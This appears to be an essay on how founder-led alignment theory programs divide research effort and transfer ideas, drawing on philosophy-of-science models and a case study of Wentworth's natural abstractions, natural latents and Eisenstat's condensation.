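The desire for credit doesn't always lead researchers to divide themselves well among rival programs. As Kitcher notes, one person who leaves a popular method may contribute too little to make an unpopular one worthwhile, so several have to move together. A laboratory director can arrange this by bringing graduate students along, but a founder with two collaborators can't if the approach needs ten people. A fellowship that puts a whole cohort on one agenda comes closer to supplying enough people, provided the fellows stay long enough to count as members of the program.

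### Real saturation and failed transfer

If a program visibly stops benefiting from more researchers after two or three people, there may be nothing for others to do because the remaining work is serial. In that case, many tiny programs are the right division of labor. This is consistent with Soares's view that alignment researchers don't stack.

A program can also stop benefiting from more researchers because nobody else can learn its concepts, even though there is plenty of work to do. From outside, this looks the same as having no work left for newcomers, since they produce nothing in either case. A funder who has to place people this year is right to send them elsewhere in both cases, but someone may be able to fix the first problem by finding a way to teach the concepts.

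The ten-researcher example suggests how much a repair could be worth. Suppose only three people ever manage to learn approach A, which limits its chance of success to 0.26. The other seven do best working on B, which brings the overall chance to 0.52. Now suppose one of the ten stops doing research and rewrites A so that anyone can learn it. The remaining nine do best with six on A and three on B, and the overall chance rises to about 0.59. The rewriting would still be worthwhile if it took three people full time, since the other seven would have a 0.53 chance. If it took four, the chance would fall to 0.50, and the community should leave A as it was.

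That calculation overstates the benefit of the rewriting, which rarely makes a difficult subject accessible to everybody. It also assumes that A improves as more people who understand it join, and an outsider can't tell whether that is true.

If people who have learned a program well enough that the founder agrees they understand it still find nothing useful to do, the program is probably saturated. If newcomers give up before they reach an open problem, or work for months on a misreading of one, the trouble is in passing on the founder's ideas. The number of members doesn't distinguish these cases. The little evidence available on the six programs suggests that not all of them saturate early. Garrabrant's recent paper has six authors, and Altair has found separate projects for several fellows at a time, although neither fact shows how much each person contributed.

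### How long rival options should survive

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how likely each program is to succeed. In papers from 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman, another philosopher of science, modeled researchers who have to find this out. He used a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which a gambler faces two machines with unknown payout rates and learns about a machine only by playing it.

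*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor 2017) explains the model with doctors who can prescribe either of two drugs. In each round, every doctor prescribes the drug that currently looks better to them, counts the successes, hears the results of the colleagues they are in contact with, and updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule. If no doctor prescribes a drug, no new results come in about it. So if a run of bad luck makes the better drug look worse to every doctor at once, they all stop prescribing it and don't find out that the poor results were bad luck.

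Zollman compared fully connected groups, in which everyone hears from everyone else, with rings, in which each person hears from two neighbors. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but the rings were more likely to agree on the better option. In a ring, an unlucky set of results reaches only a few people. The others keep trying the better option, and their neighbors eventually return to it after seeing the results.

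Stubbornness can also keep a community from abandoning a good option too early. In Zollman's basic 2010 model, a researcher's initial beliefs carry no more weight than about eight trials, and a single round supplies 1,000. When he let the initial beliefs carry the weight of thousands of trials, the fully connected groups became the most reliable, because their members didn't give up after one bad round and could learn from everyone's results. Stubborn groups arranged in rings did badly, because many of them still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. On this account, a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to protect a good option and then ends.

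Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease. A bacterium usually causes the disease, but in 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people. He had used a stain that doesn't show this bacterium well. According to the usual story, researchers believed Palmer and dropped the bacterial hypothesis until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori* about three decades later. Zollman suggested that medicine might have done better if fewer people had read Palmer's study or found it convincing.

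The usual story is probably wrong. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reports a search of English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, before Palmer published. Of 162 papers, 145 used a word containing "acid", while only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis, so Palmer's study can't have been the main reason they did. Papers in other languages might show more support for the hypothesis, but Radomski and colleagues also doubt that historians will easily find another example to replace this one. When more people read a flawed study, more people might also spot the flaw. Two earlier researchers had warned about the stain Palmer used, and Palmer cited them.

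The mathematical result is also narrower than it first looked, because less communication helps only when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. Zollman gave the better option a success rate of 0.501 and the other 0.5, and Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other numbers. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option's rate was 0.51, and vanished at 0.525. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the fully connected group found the better option 99.12% of the time, in 20 rounds on average. The ring always found it, but took 1,977 rounds.

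Alignment theory fits that description about as well as any field could, but Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies even then. Researchers can keep working on an option that looks worse, or the community can require more evidence before it drops one, while everyone still sees all the data. This is probably the best argument these models offer for founder-led programs, because a founder with strong convictions will keep working on an option through years of poor results. The argument doesn't require the founder to ignore other people's work.

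### Explorers and followers

Two options are very few for a field whose researchers don't know what their options are. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead represents a research topic as a grid of 10,201 possible approaches. The height of each square shows how important the findings there would be, and the grid is mostly flat apart from two hills. Researchers see only the squares that they or others have visited, whereas researchers in Kitcher's and Strevens's models can use the chances of success from the start.

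Ten researchers who ignored each other found both peaks in 95 runs out of 100, though sometimes only after a very long time. With 20 researchers, the typical wait halved, but adding more people beyond about 30 made little difference. "Followers", who prefer ground that others have already explored, did much worse. Ten followers never found both peaks, and 200 did so in only 12% of runs. "Mavericks", who avoid ground that others have explored, did far better than either group, and adding some to a population of followers made the followers more productive.

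This apparent support for letting founders go their own way depends heavily on details of the model. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson replied that mavericks, who deliberately seek new approaches, need not have the best strategy. They also identified errors behind the conclusion that a community gains from mixing strategies. Thoma, in *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (2015), blamed the success of all-maverick populations on implausible modeling choices. In her own landscape model, a division between explorers and followers helps, but only under some conditions. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results with new code but found that small changes to the simulated researchers' rules could matter a great deal.

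For founder-led programs, the most important thing Weisberg and Muldoon's model omits is probably the time it takes to evaluate an approach. In the model, a researcher who lands on a square immediately learns its value and can move on in the next round. A founder may spend ten years on one approach and still not know its value. When a visit takes that long, a maverick explores very few squares in a career, and it matters much more whether somebody else can take over the square or at least learn that it was empty.

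### Whether founder-led programs let go

After the initial period of disagreement, transient diversity requires researchers to see each other's results and abandon losing options. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that the mechanisms that keep a community diverse can also do harm if they stop it from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. Zollman's stubborn rings are the extreme case of this problem.

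Founder-led programs nominally meet the first requirement. Their founders publish much of their work openly, and Dovetail even suggests another founder's open problem to its fellows. But a doctor in Zollman's model can understand a colleague's results at once, because they are a count of successes. A reader who can't follow a founder's definitions may see every post and still not know whether the program is doing well. The programs can therefore behave like a ring network, or like separate individuals, even if everything they produce is public.

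There is less evidence that they meet the second condition. People sometimes change their minds about whole areas, as Ngo did when he took up agent foundations after years of doubting it. Garrabrant replaced finite factored sets with factored space models, but that was a revision within one program. Soares tried and failed to get leaders to work in the same direction, which suggests that founders don't move easily, although he wasn't asking them to follow a program that had already won.

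In fairness to the founders, no program has yet produced a result that should make the others give up. The researchers in Zollman's models get a score every round, and the scores eventually weaken even strong beliefs. An alignment theorist may go years without any result that rivals would accept as a success or a failure. Someone who stays with a program under those conditions may be protecting a good idea or wasting a career, and the bandit models can't distinguish the two until the field has some equivalent of a score. Asking founders to be less stubborn would probably send them all toward whichever program currently looked most promising, as when Kitcher's chemists all ended up using X-rays.

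## Why a founder's results are hard for others to use

Other researchers have no scores like those in Zollman's models, so they can judge a founder's program only by learning it well enough to check the work. For them to build on it, the founder has to turn an intuition into a definition and prove a theorem about it. Someone then has to write up the theorem so that strangers can check it, and the write-up has to lead them to a problem they can work on. Any of these steps can fail, and a newcomer who gets stuck often can't tell which one did.

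John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is an unusually well-documented case. Two detailed reviews of it appeared in March 2023, and Wentworth replied to both.

### From an intuition to a definition

Wentworth began with bacteria and financial markets. In episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, he points out that biologists describe an *E. coli* bacterium as collecting information about its surroundings and deciding where to swim. But their models of the bacterium contain only chemical reactions with some feedback loops, and nobody has a method for finding a goal or a picture of the world in those models. Wentworth wants a mathematical theory that supplies such a method for bacteria, markets and neural networks.

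Part of that theory has to explain which concepts a mind will use. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds, including those of people and AI systems, learn similar concepts. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, and so would almost any other creature in the room. The mouse has no use for the position of each of the cat's hairs, because those details never affect the mouse in a way it could predict. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system probably has internal counterparts of many human concepts, and people could look for them.

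Wentworth's proposed definition of natural abstractions relies on redundancy. An observer can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but can't work out the motion of one particular atom from a patch on the far side. The gear's speed is therefore redundant information, and Wentworth claims that natural abstractions depend only on such information. One way to make this exact is to take a set of variables and repeatedly redraw one at random, given the current values of the rest. Any information about the original values that remains after many redraws must have been present in more than one place.

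Researchers can prove theorems even when they start from a wrong definition. Wentworth's example in the interview is modularity, or how far a system consists of separate parts. Researchers usually measure it in neural networks with formulas from graph theory, which he considers a rough stand-in. Some modular systems will fail this test and some that aren't modular will pass, so theorems based on it will need restrictive assumptions and have weak conclusions. He thinks people find better definitions by starting with an intuition and looking at real examples than by searching through possible theorems.

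A founder's intuition is hard to pass on. When reviewers doubted that agent foundations needs a theory of abstraction so early, Wentworth agreed that the need isn't clear from outside. He thought people would have to spend a lot of time trying and failing to solve the problems themselves before they saw it. He may be right, but that is a lot of work for a newcomer who only wants to find out whether a program is worth joining. It is also hard to tell whether a critic lacks the intuition or has it and thinks it is mistaken.

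### What the Telephone theorem establishes

The Telephone theorem, an early result of the program, is about information passing along a chain. In a long game of telephone, for example, the first person sees a card with a color, red or black, and a digit from 0 to 9, and whispers both to the next person. Everyone repeats the color correctly, but one time in ten a person misses the digit and passes on a random one. The chance that nobody has missed the digit is 35% after ten handovers and about 0.5% after fifty, so someone far down the line knows the color but has practically no idea of the digit.

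People in the line can pass on only what they heard, so the amount of information about the card can fall but never rise. It can't fall below zero either, so the losses must eventually become tiny. From then on, neighbors would make almost the same guess about the card, with almost the same confidence. Formally, the theorem is about a chain M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The probabilities that an observer of Mₙ should assign to the possible values of M₁ converge as n grows. In the example, the limit is certainty about the color and equal odds on all ten digits.

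Wentworth took this to mean that over long distances information either survives perfectly or disappears completely. He thought it survives through exact constraints, such as the rule that neighbors always agree about the color. Exact constraints are much easier to compute than arbitrary statistical relationships, so he hoped the theorem would help him build a tool for finding the abstractions in a real system.

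The theorem doesn't imply that only a short summary survives at a distance, although Wentworth sometimes cited it for that. If everyone in the line has perfect hearing, both the digit and the color survive, and the theorem still holds.

Or suppose that people can mishear the color too, but each person is more careful than the last. The first handover goes wrong one time in 16, and the chance of error halves with each handover after that. These chances add up to one in eight, so a person at any distance has at least a seven in eight chance of hearing the right color, even though no handover is perfectly reliable. So information can survive forever without any exact constraint. Wentworth discussed this point in the post that introduced the theorem but left it out of a later summary, so anyone who read only the summary could easily get it wrong.

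### Three outsiders and the missing mathematician

Wentworth had spread his theory of natural abstractions in small pieces across many posts and had stated most of the mathematics informally. *Natural abstractions*, the longer of the 2023 reviews, by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, gathered this material and divided the hypothesis into nine separate claims. These range from claims that are hard to dispute, such as that the world allows useful simplified descriptions, to bold ones, such as that minds draw on a roughly discrete set of concepts rather than a smooth continuum. Chan wrote a full proof of the Telephone theorem. Lang proved a second theorem, that most variables in a system with a short statistical summary must follow one convenient family of probability distributions.

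They also talked to Wentworth. In a 2022 update, he had mentioned a proof that connected the second theorem to natural abstractions, but he told the reviewers that the proof was wrong and that he now saw an 80% chance that the statement itself was false. The first theorem in his post on redundant information had an incorrect proof sketch too, and might also be false. An outsider who relied on the posts might have wasted months building on either result.

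Most of the gaps Chan, Lang and Jenner found are between the theorems and the claims. No theorem implies that different minds learn similar concepts, or that those concepts form a discrete set. The mathematics also measures how much information a description contains, but not how hard it is to extract. A message in an unbreakable code contains the same information as the original, so two minds could share an abstraction under this definition and still be unable to translate between their versions of it.

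Another problem is that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of one partly reveals the position of the other, so the pair contains redundant information. Physicists could equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, and the redundancy can then vanish. Finally, the theorems concern infinite distances, while useful concepts apply at ordinary ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy.

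The reviewers thought abstraction was an important subject for alignment and were glad someone was working on it. They were less convinced that this theory was a good way to find out whether the hypothesis is true. Wentworth had developed the theory to prepare for experiments, and three times in 2021 he seemed to expect to run them soon. Almost two years after he announced the project, there had been no major test. Researchers who compare the insides of neural networks were already gathering evidence, some of it for the hypothesis and some against.

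Critics of Wentworth's method said that he stated claims imprecisely, ran few experiments and said little about earlier research. They argue that a vague claim is hard to refute because a critic has to refute every reading of it, while a single counterexample refutes an exact claim. Wentworth had favored a division of labor in which he sketched results and other people made them rigorous. In one post he wrote that he would mostly ignore the mathematical subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later." The two main theorems had been public for about a year and a half before the first complete proofs appeared.

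Wentworth conceded the points about infinite distances and the difficulty of translating between minds, and said he had been working on both. He admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the claim about short summaries basically proven. He later added that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts.

Wentworth disagreed about the choice of variables, arguing that physical influences are local and so strongly favor one way of dividing a system into parts. One reviewer remained doubtful, since a center of mass combines the positions of many particles and is still reasonable to track. Wentworth had also run some experiments. An attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, basically failed, but another with an image-generating network worked quite well. He hadn't written up either, so others could learn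 little from them.

### A reader with 36 hours of help

Nate Soares had tried to understand the same work about a year earlier. He was unusually well prepared, because he had developed a similar idea at MIRI. He kept asking Wentworth questions during a trip that lasted about 36 hours, and they continued the discussion online, but he still didn't understand the details well enough to finish the review he had planned. He eventually published it unfinished, twelve days after Chan, Lang and Jenner published theirs, which he thought was better overall.

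Whenever Soares looked closely at Wentworth's technical ideas, he found them "oversold and underwhelming". When he offered a counterexample to one theorem, Wentworth explained that it didn't count because the variables couldn't repeat. That meant the theorem applied only to an infinite number of variables. Soares then came up with a case where the answers for longer and longer finite lists did not approach the answer for the infinite one. But he wanted a theory that could explain concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows. He remained enthusiastic about the direction of the research, and thought somebody could probably repair the theorem.

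Another of their exchanges shows how much work it can take to make a claim checkable. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than agents are, because a market will pass up a guaranteed gain. Soares objected in general terms several times without success, so he reduced the claim to an example with two traders. If somebody offers a deal that costs Alice $1 and gives Bob $3, Alice refuses. If the next offer is the reverse, Bob refuses. Accepting both would have left each of them $2 richer, and two capable traders would find a way to do so. Wentworth then seemed to change his mind on the spot. Soares had not seen anybody else work through Wentworth's claims in this way.

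Some readers didn't think Wentworth had oversold anything. One had asked him about his progress every month or two, and Wentworth had always said that he thought he was making some but had nothing very robust in the mathematics yet. Much of this reader's impression came from talking with him, which most people who read the posts hadn't done. Soares replied that Wentworth had given him similar warnings but had still oversold the results. Wentworth thought that they had talked when he was most optimistic about the mathematics, but he doubted that this explained the whole difference.

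In the two reviews, four capable people who liked the direction of the research all ran into the gap between the infinite and finite cases, which is good evidence that careless reading wasn't the problem. Outsiders could reconstruct the work, but it took three of them, more than three years after Wentworth began. Only he could tell them which proofs had failed, and a result has fully transferred only when people can use it without the founder. Even with his help, they had to leave the argument about redundant information as a sketch.

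Criticism was also slow to reach people. Soares knew about the finite case for about a year before he published, so anyone who took up the theorem in the meantime might have had to rediscover the problem. A reader of his review remarked that in other fields full of smart people, informal results don't go unexamined for months. The reader couldn't tell whether the cause was a lack of money or talent.

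It is less certain that the clearer account led many people to new problems, although outsiders did later connect Wentworth's natural latents with Sam Eisenstat's condensation. One reader often returns to *Natural abstractions* to explain the hypothesis to people. But one of the three reviewers later doubted that it had been particularly useful, because researchers seemed to discuss the subject much less than in 2023. The reviewer guessed that this was partly because Wentworth was writing less about it and no longer mentored junior researchers in MATS, a training program for the field. If so, many newcomers had depended on Wentworth to introduce them to the theory, even after a better text was available.

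### Whether forums reward starting over

Alignment researchers may also get too little credit for connecting their work to anyone else's. The commenter who partly blamed forums for results not building on one another gave the example of active inference, a theory from neuroscience developed by Karl Friston and others. In this theory, an organism constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the organism either revises it or acts to make it come true. The commenter thought that alignment researchers could have understood agency and predictive systems several years sooner if they had built on this theory. The commenter added that academics don't enjoy literature reviews either, but do them because journals require them.

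The predictive systems here are language models, which some alignment researchers call simulators, after an essay of that name. The evidence of duplicated work is fairly direct. In a comment on *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, the person who wrote the simulators essay says they didn't know about active inference at the time and have since merged the two sets of ideas. Jan Kulveit, interviewed in AXRP's episode *32* (2024), makes a similar connection in a paper that treats language models as unusual active inference agents. *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* was written mainly to introduce alignment researchers to active inference, which seemed highly relevant but seldom came up on their forum.

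However, the estimate of several years is only a guess, and it assumes that active inference was ready to use. One reader questioned Friston after a guest lecture, then spent several days working through the papers, using a bandit problem as a test case. Very few papers had concrete examples, and those that did often skipped important parts of the mathematics. The papers also didn't all use the same model. Published research can evidently be about as hard to pick up as a founder's posts.

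Connections to earlier work can still save readers much effort. Wentworth noted that his redrawing procedure is equivalent to a standard family of statistical methods, and Chan, Lang and Jenner identify it more exactly as Gibbs sampling. A statistician told this can grasp the definition almost immediately. The reviewers wanted many more such links, which would also help readers see which parts of the theory are new.

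Newcomers to agent foundations may have trouble finding anything to build on. One person observed that most people who do MIRI-style research think most of the others are going about it all wrong. A researcher who publishes mainly outside the forum had noticed the same thing, though much less in academic papers. This researcher wrote that people can do preparadigmatic work by finding flaws in someone else's framework or by finding a useful new one, and that the forum contained almost only the first kind. After about twenty such posts, a reader can guess how the next one will go. The researcher advised newcomers not to focus on engaging with MIRI or collecting points on the forum.

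One of these complaints is about too many new frameworks and the other is about too many attacks on existing ones, but people can do either without extending anyone else's result. Criticism can help people build on each other's work, though. Chan, Lang and Jenner criticized Wentworth at length and proved his theorems in the same review. An academic AI researcher welcomed reviews of this kind and thought alignment researchers would build on each other's work better if they investigated each other's approaches more often.

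Forum readers sometimes reward this work too. Soares's review earned 176 points, and a catalogue of other people's research agendas, published later that year, earned 349. Neither complaint is based on a count of posts, so we don't know how strongly the forum favors starting over.

### When precision comes too early

Wentworth answered criticism of his method by arguing that researchers should add formality only when they know it is the right kind. He expected the final theory to deal with finite approximations but didn't yet know the best way to handle them, so he sketched his proofs at the level of detail he thought would survive. He thought academia pushes people to make their work easy to defend at the expense of finding the truth, so that they add an arbitrary assumption to complete a proof even if the assumption fits reality poorly. If he is right, peer review could leave a field with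 rigorous theorems about the wrong concept, which later researchers would have to cite and extend.

One reviewer partly sympathized with this, and admitted adding things to papers only to make them defensible. The reviewers had also advised working on the conceptual gaps before making the existing results more rigorous. But the same reviewer thought that more precision would get Wentworth to true results faster, and that his style of argument would work well for very few people in the long run. The reviewer suggested that someone with a different style of thinking should write a second account of almost any piece of research.

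By comparison, earlier academic researchers on redundancy wanted to measure the information that two sources share about a third thing, and wrote down the properties a good measure should have. Those properties turned out to conflict, and many rival definitions followed. Wentworth could fairly say that this field formalized its concept too soon, but nobody could have proved the conflict without stating the properties exactly. He can also give a definite reason for not using this approach, because it deals with small systems, where he doesn't expect any measure to have the properties he needs.

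His defense is a good reason not to polish a proof that will soon be obsolete, but it doesn't justify leaving readers unsure what has been proved. A founder can say that a theorem works only for infinitely many variables, or that a proof has failed, without choosing a new formalism. Wentworth could have written a short public list of such corrections in an afternoon, and it would probably have saved Soares and the three reviewers much of their work.

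## When outsiders connected two programs

Two and a half years after those reviews, Wentworth and David Lorell published a much tidier account of part of the theory. That same year, Sam Eisenstat published condensation, a theory of concepts he had developed separately. Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang, who belonged to neither program, then proved several theorems linking the two theories. Their work is the clearest recent case of outsiders building on the ideas of two founders at once.

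### What makes a latent variable natural

A latent variable, or latent, is a hidden quantity that explains what people observe, as one infection can explain several symptoms. Two people can make identical predictions using quite different latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one such person can be sure that the other's latents contain the same information as their own.

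Suppose both people divide their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that once someone knows Λ, seeing one part gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. H stands for entropy, so H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy.

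For example, two thermometers hang in a room whose temperature is equally likely to be in the tens or the twenties. Each shows the correct first digit and a random last digit. The first digit is a natural latent. It satisfies redundancy because anyone can read it off either thermometer. It satisfies mediation because the two readings are independent once the first digit is known. The chance that the first thermometer shows 14 and the second shows 17 is 1 in 200, twice what it would be if the readings were unrelated. Given that the first digit is 1, the chance is 1 in 100, which is the product of the two separate chances, 1/10 × 1/10.

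Other candidates fail one of the two tests. A constant passes the redundancy test but leaves the readings correlated, so it fails the mediation test. The full first reading passes the mediation test, but it fails the redundancy test because the second thermometer gives no information about its last digit, which leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty.

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. The exact case has a short proof. If someone can compute a quantity from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, then the quantity is independent of itself given Λ. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Λ must fix the quantity's value. Therefore, two natural latents for the same observations determine each other.

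The second theorem answers the question about translation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, only if hers is natural. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's has to be recoverable from each.

Real measurements contain errors. If each thermometer gets the first digit wrong one time in 100, every pair of readings becomes possible and there is no exact natural latent, but the theorems still hold approximately. Each reading leaves about 0.08 bits of doubt about the true digit, and the errors add up, so Bob's latent can leave at most about 0.16 bits of doubt. With one error in ten, that limit rises to 0.94 bits, which makes the guarantee nearly useless because the digit has only one bit of entropy.

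These results need only two observations, so they avoid the problem with infinitely many variables that Soares and the other reviewers found. The objection about the choice of variables still applies, because the results assume that Alice and Bob divide the world in the same way.

### How condensation organizes information

Eisenstat's theory starts from the effort of answering questions. Demski explains it in a 2025 review, *Condensation*, with an information desk whose clerks keep answers in notebooks tagged with the questions they help answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The amount stored doesn't matter, but the clerk wants to carry as little as possible. Ordinary compression would shrink the whole library, but the clerk would have to unpack all of it for every visitor. In a follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, Demski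 calls the alternative local relevance, because answering a typical question takes only a small part of the information.

In the probabilistic version, the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent Λ_A has a label A, the set of observations to which it contributes, and the latents that contribute to an observation must together be enough to reconstruct it. The cost of asking about a set of observations B is

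score(B) = the sum of H(Λ_A | latents with larger labels containing A), over every A that overlaps B

The score is never lower than the entropy of the observations in B. A condensation is perfect if its score equals that entropy for every possible B. The thermometer example shows how a model can fail to be perfect.

| How the readings are stored | Bits to recover the first reading | Bits to recover both readings |
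|---|---|---|
| First digit shared, last digits separate | 4.32 | 7.64 |
| Each reading stored whole | 4.32 | 8.64 |
| Both readings in one shared latent | 7.64 | 7.64 |
| Entropy, the lowest possible score | 4.32 | 7.64 |

Storing each reading whole stores the first digit twice, while putting everything in one latent means that someone who wants one reading has to retrieve both.

Gillen and Chiang use a richer example with 36 points on a plane. The points always form four clusters of roughly the same shape, arranged in two neighboring pairs. One model generates the points in order, each depending on all the earlier ones. Answering a question about the first ten points then requires no more than it should, but answering one about the last point alone requires all the others. Another model turns a single random vector into all 36 points at once, and scores well only on the question about all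 of them.

A hierarchical model scores much better. It has one latent for the common shape, one for the position of each pair of clusters, one for the center of each cluster, and a little noise for each point. Someone asking about one cluster then doesn't have to read the centers of the others. The score still isn't perfect, because someone asking about a single point has to read the exact center of its cluster, and the point gives only approximate information about that center.

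In a perfect condensation, therefore, each latent must be recoverable from any one of the observations it contributes to, which is close to redundancy. Any dependence between latents must also run through latents with larger labels. Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same observations agree in that, for any set A, one model's latents for A and all larger sets containing A together determine the other model's, and vice versa. Another theorem covers imperfect condensations, with looser bounds because information can leak between neighboring sets.

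Some data have no good condensation. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, no two of the three variables share any information. Storing all three separately takes 3 bits, although the entropy is only 2 bits because any two determine the third. Shared latents can reduce the total to 2 bits, but answering a question about the third variable alone then takes 2 bits instead of 1.

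### What Gillen and Chiang proved

Eisenstat's paper noted the resemblance to Wentworth's work, but according to Gillen and Chiang, nobody had worked through the mathematics. The two did so during a research residency and posted the results on 4 March 2026.

They showed that any natural latent yields a condensation. They gave the natural latent the label for the full set of observations, stored each observation whole under its own label, and left every other latent empty. Redundancy ensures that reading the shared latent adds almost nothing to the score, since even one observation would have revealed it. Mediation keeps the separate parts from repeating each other. If both conditions hold to within ε, every score is within 2ε of the best possible.

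The reverse direction is harder because a condensation can have structure that a single natural latent can't represent. Suppose Dana and Eli attended Monday's meeting, Eli and Fay attended Tuesday's, and each meeting ended with a coin toss. Each observation is what one person knows. A condensation puts Monday's toss under Dana and Eli and Tuesday's under Eli and Fay, and every score is perfect. But no natural latent exists for all three, since they have no uncertain fact in common.

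Given any approximate condensation, Gillen and Chiang can construct a weak natural latent for any group of observations. They bundle every latent that contributes to more than one observation in the group. The bundle approximately satisfies mediation and can be recovered from the group with any one observation left out, though perhaps not from a single observation. In the example, any two people know both tosses between them, but Dana alone doesn't know Tuesday's. If almost all the information shared within the group is common to every observation, the latents that contribute to all the observations form a full natural latent. This happens with just Dana and Eli, whose natural latent is Monday's toss.

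Gillen and Chiang also derived the agreement theorem for exact natural latents from Eisenstat's theorem. Two natural latents for the same observations give two perfect condensations, with each latent at the top. Nothing sits above these latents, because no label is larger than the full set, so they must determine each other. Eisenstat's theorem covers many more models, but its guarantee is weaker for latents lower down, because recovering one may require both its counterpart and everything above that counterpart.

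### How much the agreement counts for

People who favor exploration can cite this result as an example. Wentworth had been asking which information survives at a distance and when two minds can translate each other's concepts, while Eisenstat's score measures how efficiently information can be retrieved. It isn't obvious in advance that efficient retrieval should require latents to be recoverable from single observations. The two also disagreed about what they were doing. Eisenstat considered Wentworth's theory too objective and wanted one about what different minds have in common, although Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation picks out a correct set of latents anyway.

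Other people also took up the work quickly. Gillen and Chiang posted their theorems six months after *Natural Latents*, whereas complete proofs of the main theorems in Wentworth's earlier theory took a year and a half to appear. Clearer writing probably helped, since *Natural Latents* has exact statements and full proofs, and Demski had already explained condensation to a wider audience. The residency also provided time and money. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* advertised six weeks in London or online, with mentors and a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000. Iliad called the residency a pilot in the *Announcement* of its later programs, and replaced it with a month of teaching and a separate three-month fellowship.

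The two programs were not very independent, though. Demski describes their goals and methods as similar, and both use entropy and networks of conditional probabilities to decide which latents a model should have. The people who connected them came from the same small community. Gillen used to work on a MIRI team, and Chiang, who posts as Daniel C, is a master's student and former Dovetail fellow. Eisenstat and five others also wrote the factored space models paper that *Natural abstractions* lists, so Garrabrant's program isn't a fully independent third source of evidence.

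A more serious limit is that the theorems are true whether or not real minds use concepts of this kind. Two programs that assume concepts have a compact mathematical theory can reach compatible definitions even if the assumption is false. Their agreement should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of c, the chance that the shared premise is wrong. The agreement is better evidence about the programs, because it shows that outsiders could understand the definitions well enough to prove new results with them, which had been much harder with Wentworth's earlier posts.

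It is also a little awkward that nobody had done this before. Wentworth had worked mainly on natural latents through 2023 and 2024, and Eisenstat knew the theories were alike, yet the comparison was left to two people on a short residency. Most of their proofs need a few lines of standard entropy inequalities. The post received 83 points and no comments. Other connections between programs may be just as easy to find, and founders may have little reason to look for them.

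### What people have added since

Chiang has continued to work on natural latents and, in later notes, showed how to simplify the search for one. For n observations and a latent Λ, the total redundancy error is n × H(Λ) minus the sum of the information that Λ shares with each observation. If the entropy of Λ is fixed, increasing that sum reduces the redundancy error, and the largest possible sum also gives the best mediation. Someone searching for a latent can therefore maximize the sum, and has to trade off the redundancy and mediation errors only when choosing the entropy.

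Chiang also worked on a conjecture about a looser kind of natural latent, where seeing the second observation adds almost nothing to what the first reveals about Λ, but neither has to reveal Λ completely. The conjecture is that a latent of this kind can always be replaced by one that each observation nearly determines. Chiang proved that the conjecture holds if there is always a replacement that is a function of the observations and shares the same amount of information with each of them, and with both together. The existence of such a replacement in every case is still unproved.

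Gillen found a problem in the version of condensation that uses strings of bits instead of random variables. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a long random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. Ideally, a shared string would record the 70%, and a separate string would record each bit. But each separate string must be at least one bit long, while each observed bit carries only about 0.88 bits of information once the 70% is known. A thousand separate strings therefore take at least 1,000 bits, when about 880 would be enough. Gillen thinks Eisenstat has a possible remedy, perhaps unfinished, in which the shared string supplies probabilities for scoring the others.

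Eisenstat has begun to give other people problems to work on. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) cites Gillen and Chiang's post as background, thanks Gillen for comments, and invites anyone making a serious effort on the problems to get in touch. One problem is to find more natural examples of data that condense almost perfectly. Eisenstat calls the current example artificial. It uses dice of unknown bias, and each observation combines several rolls.

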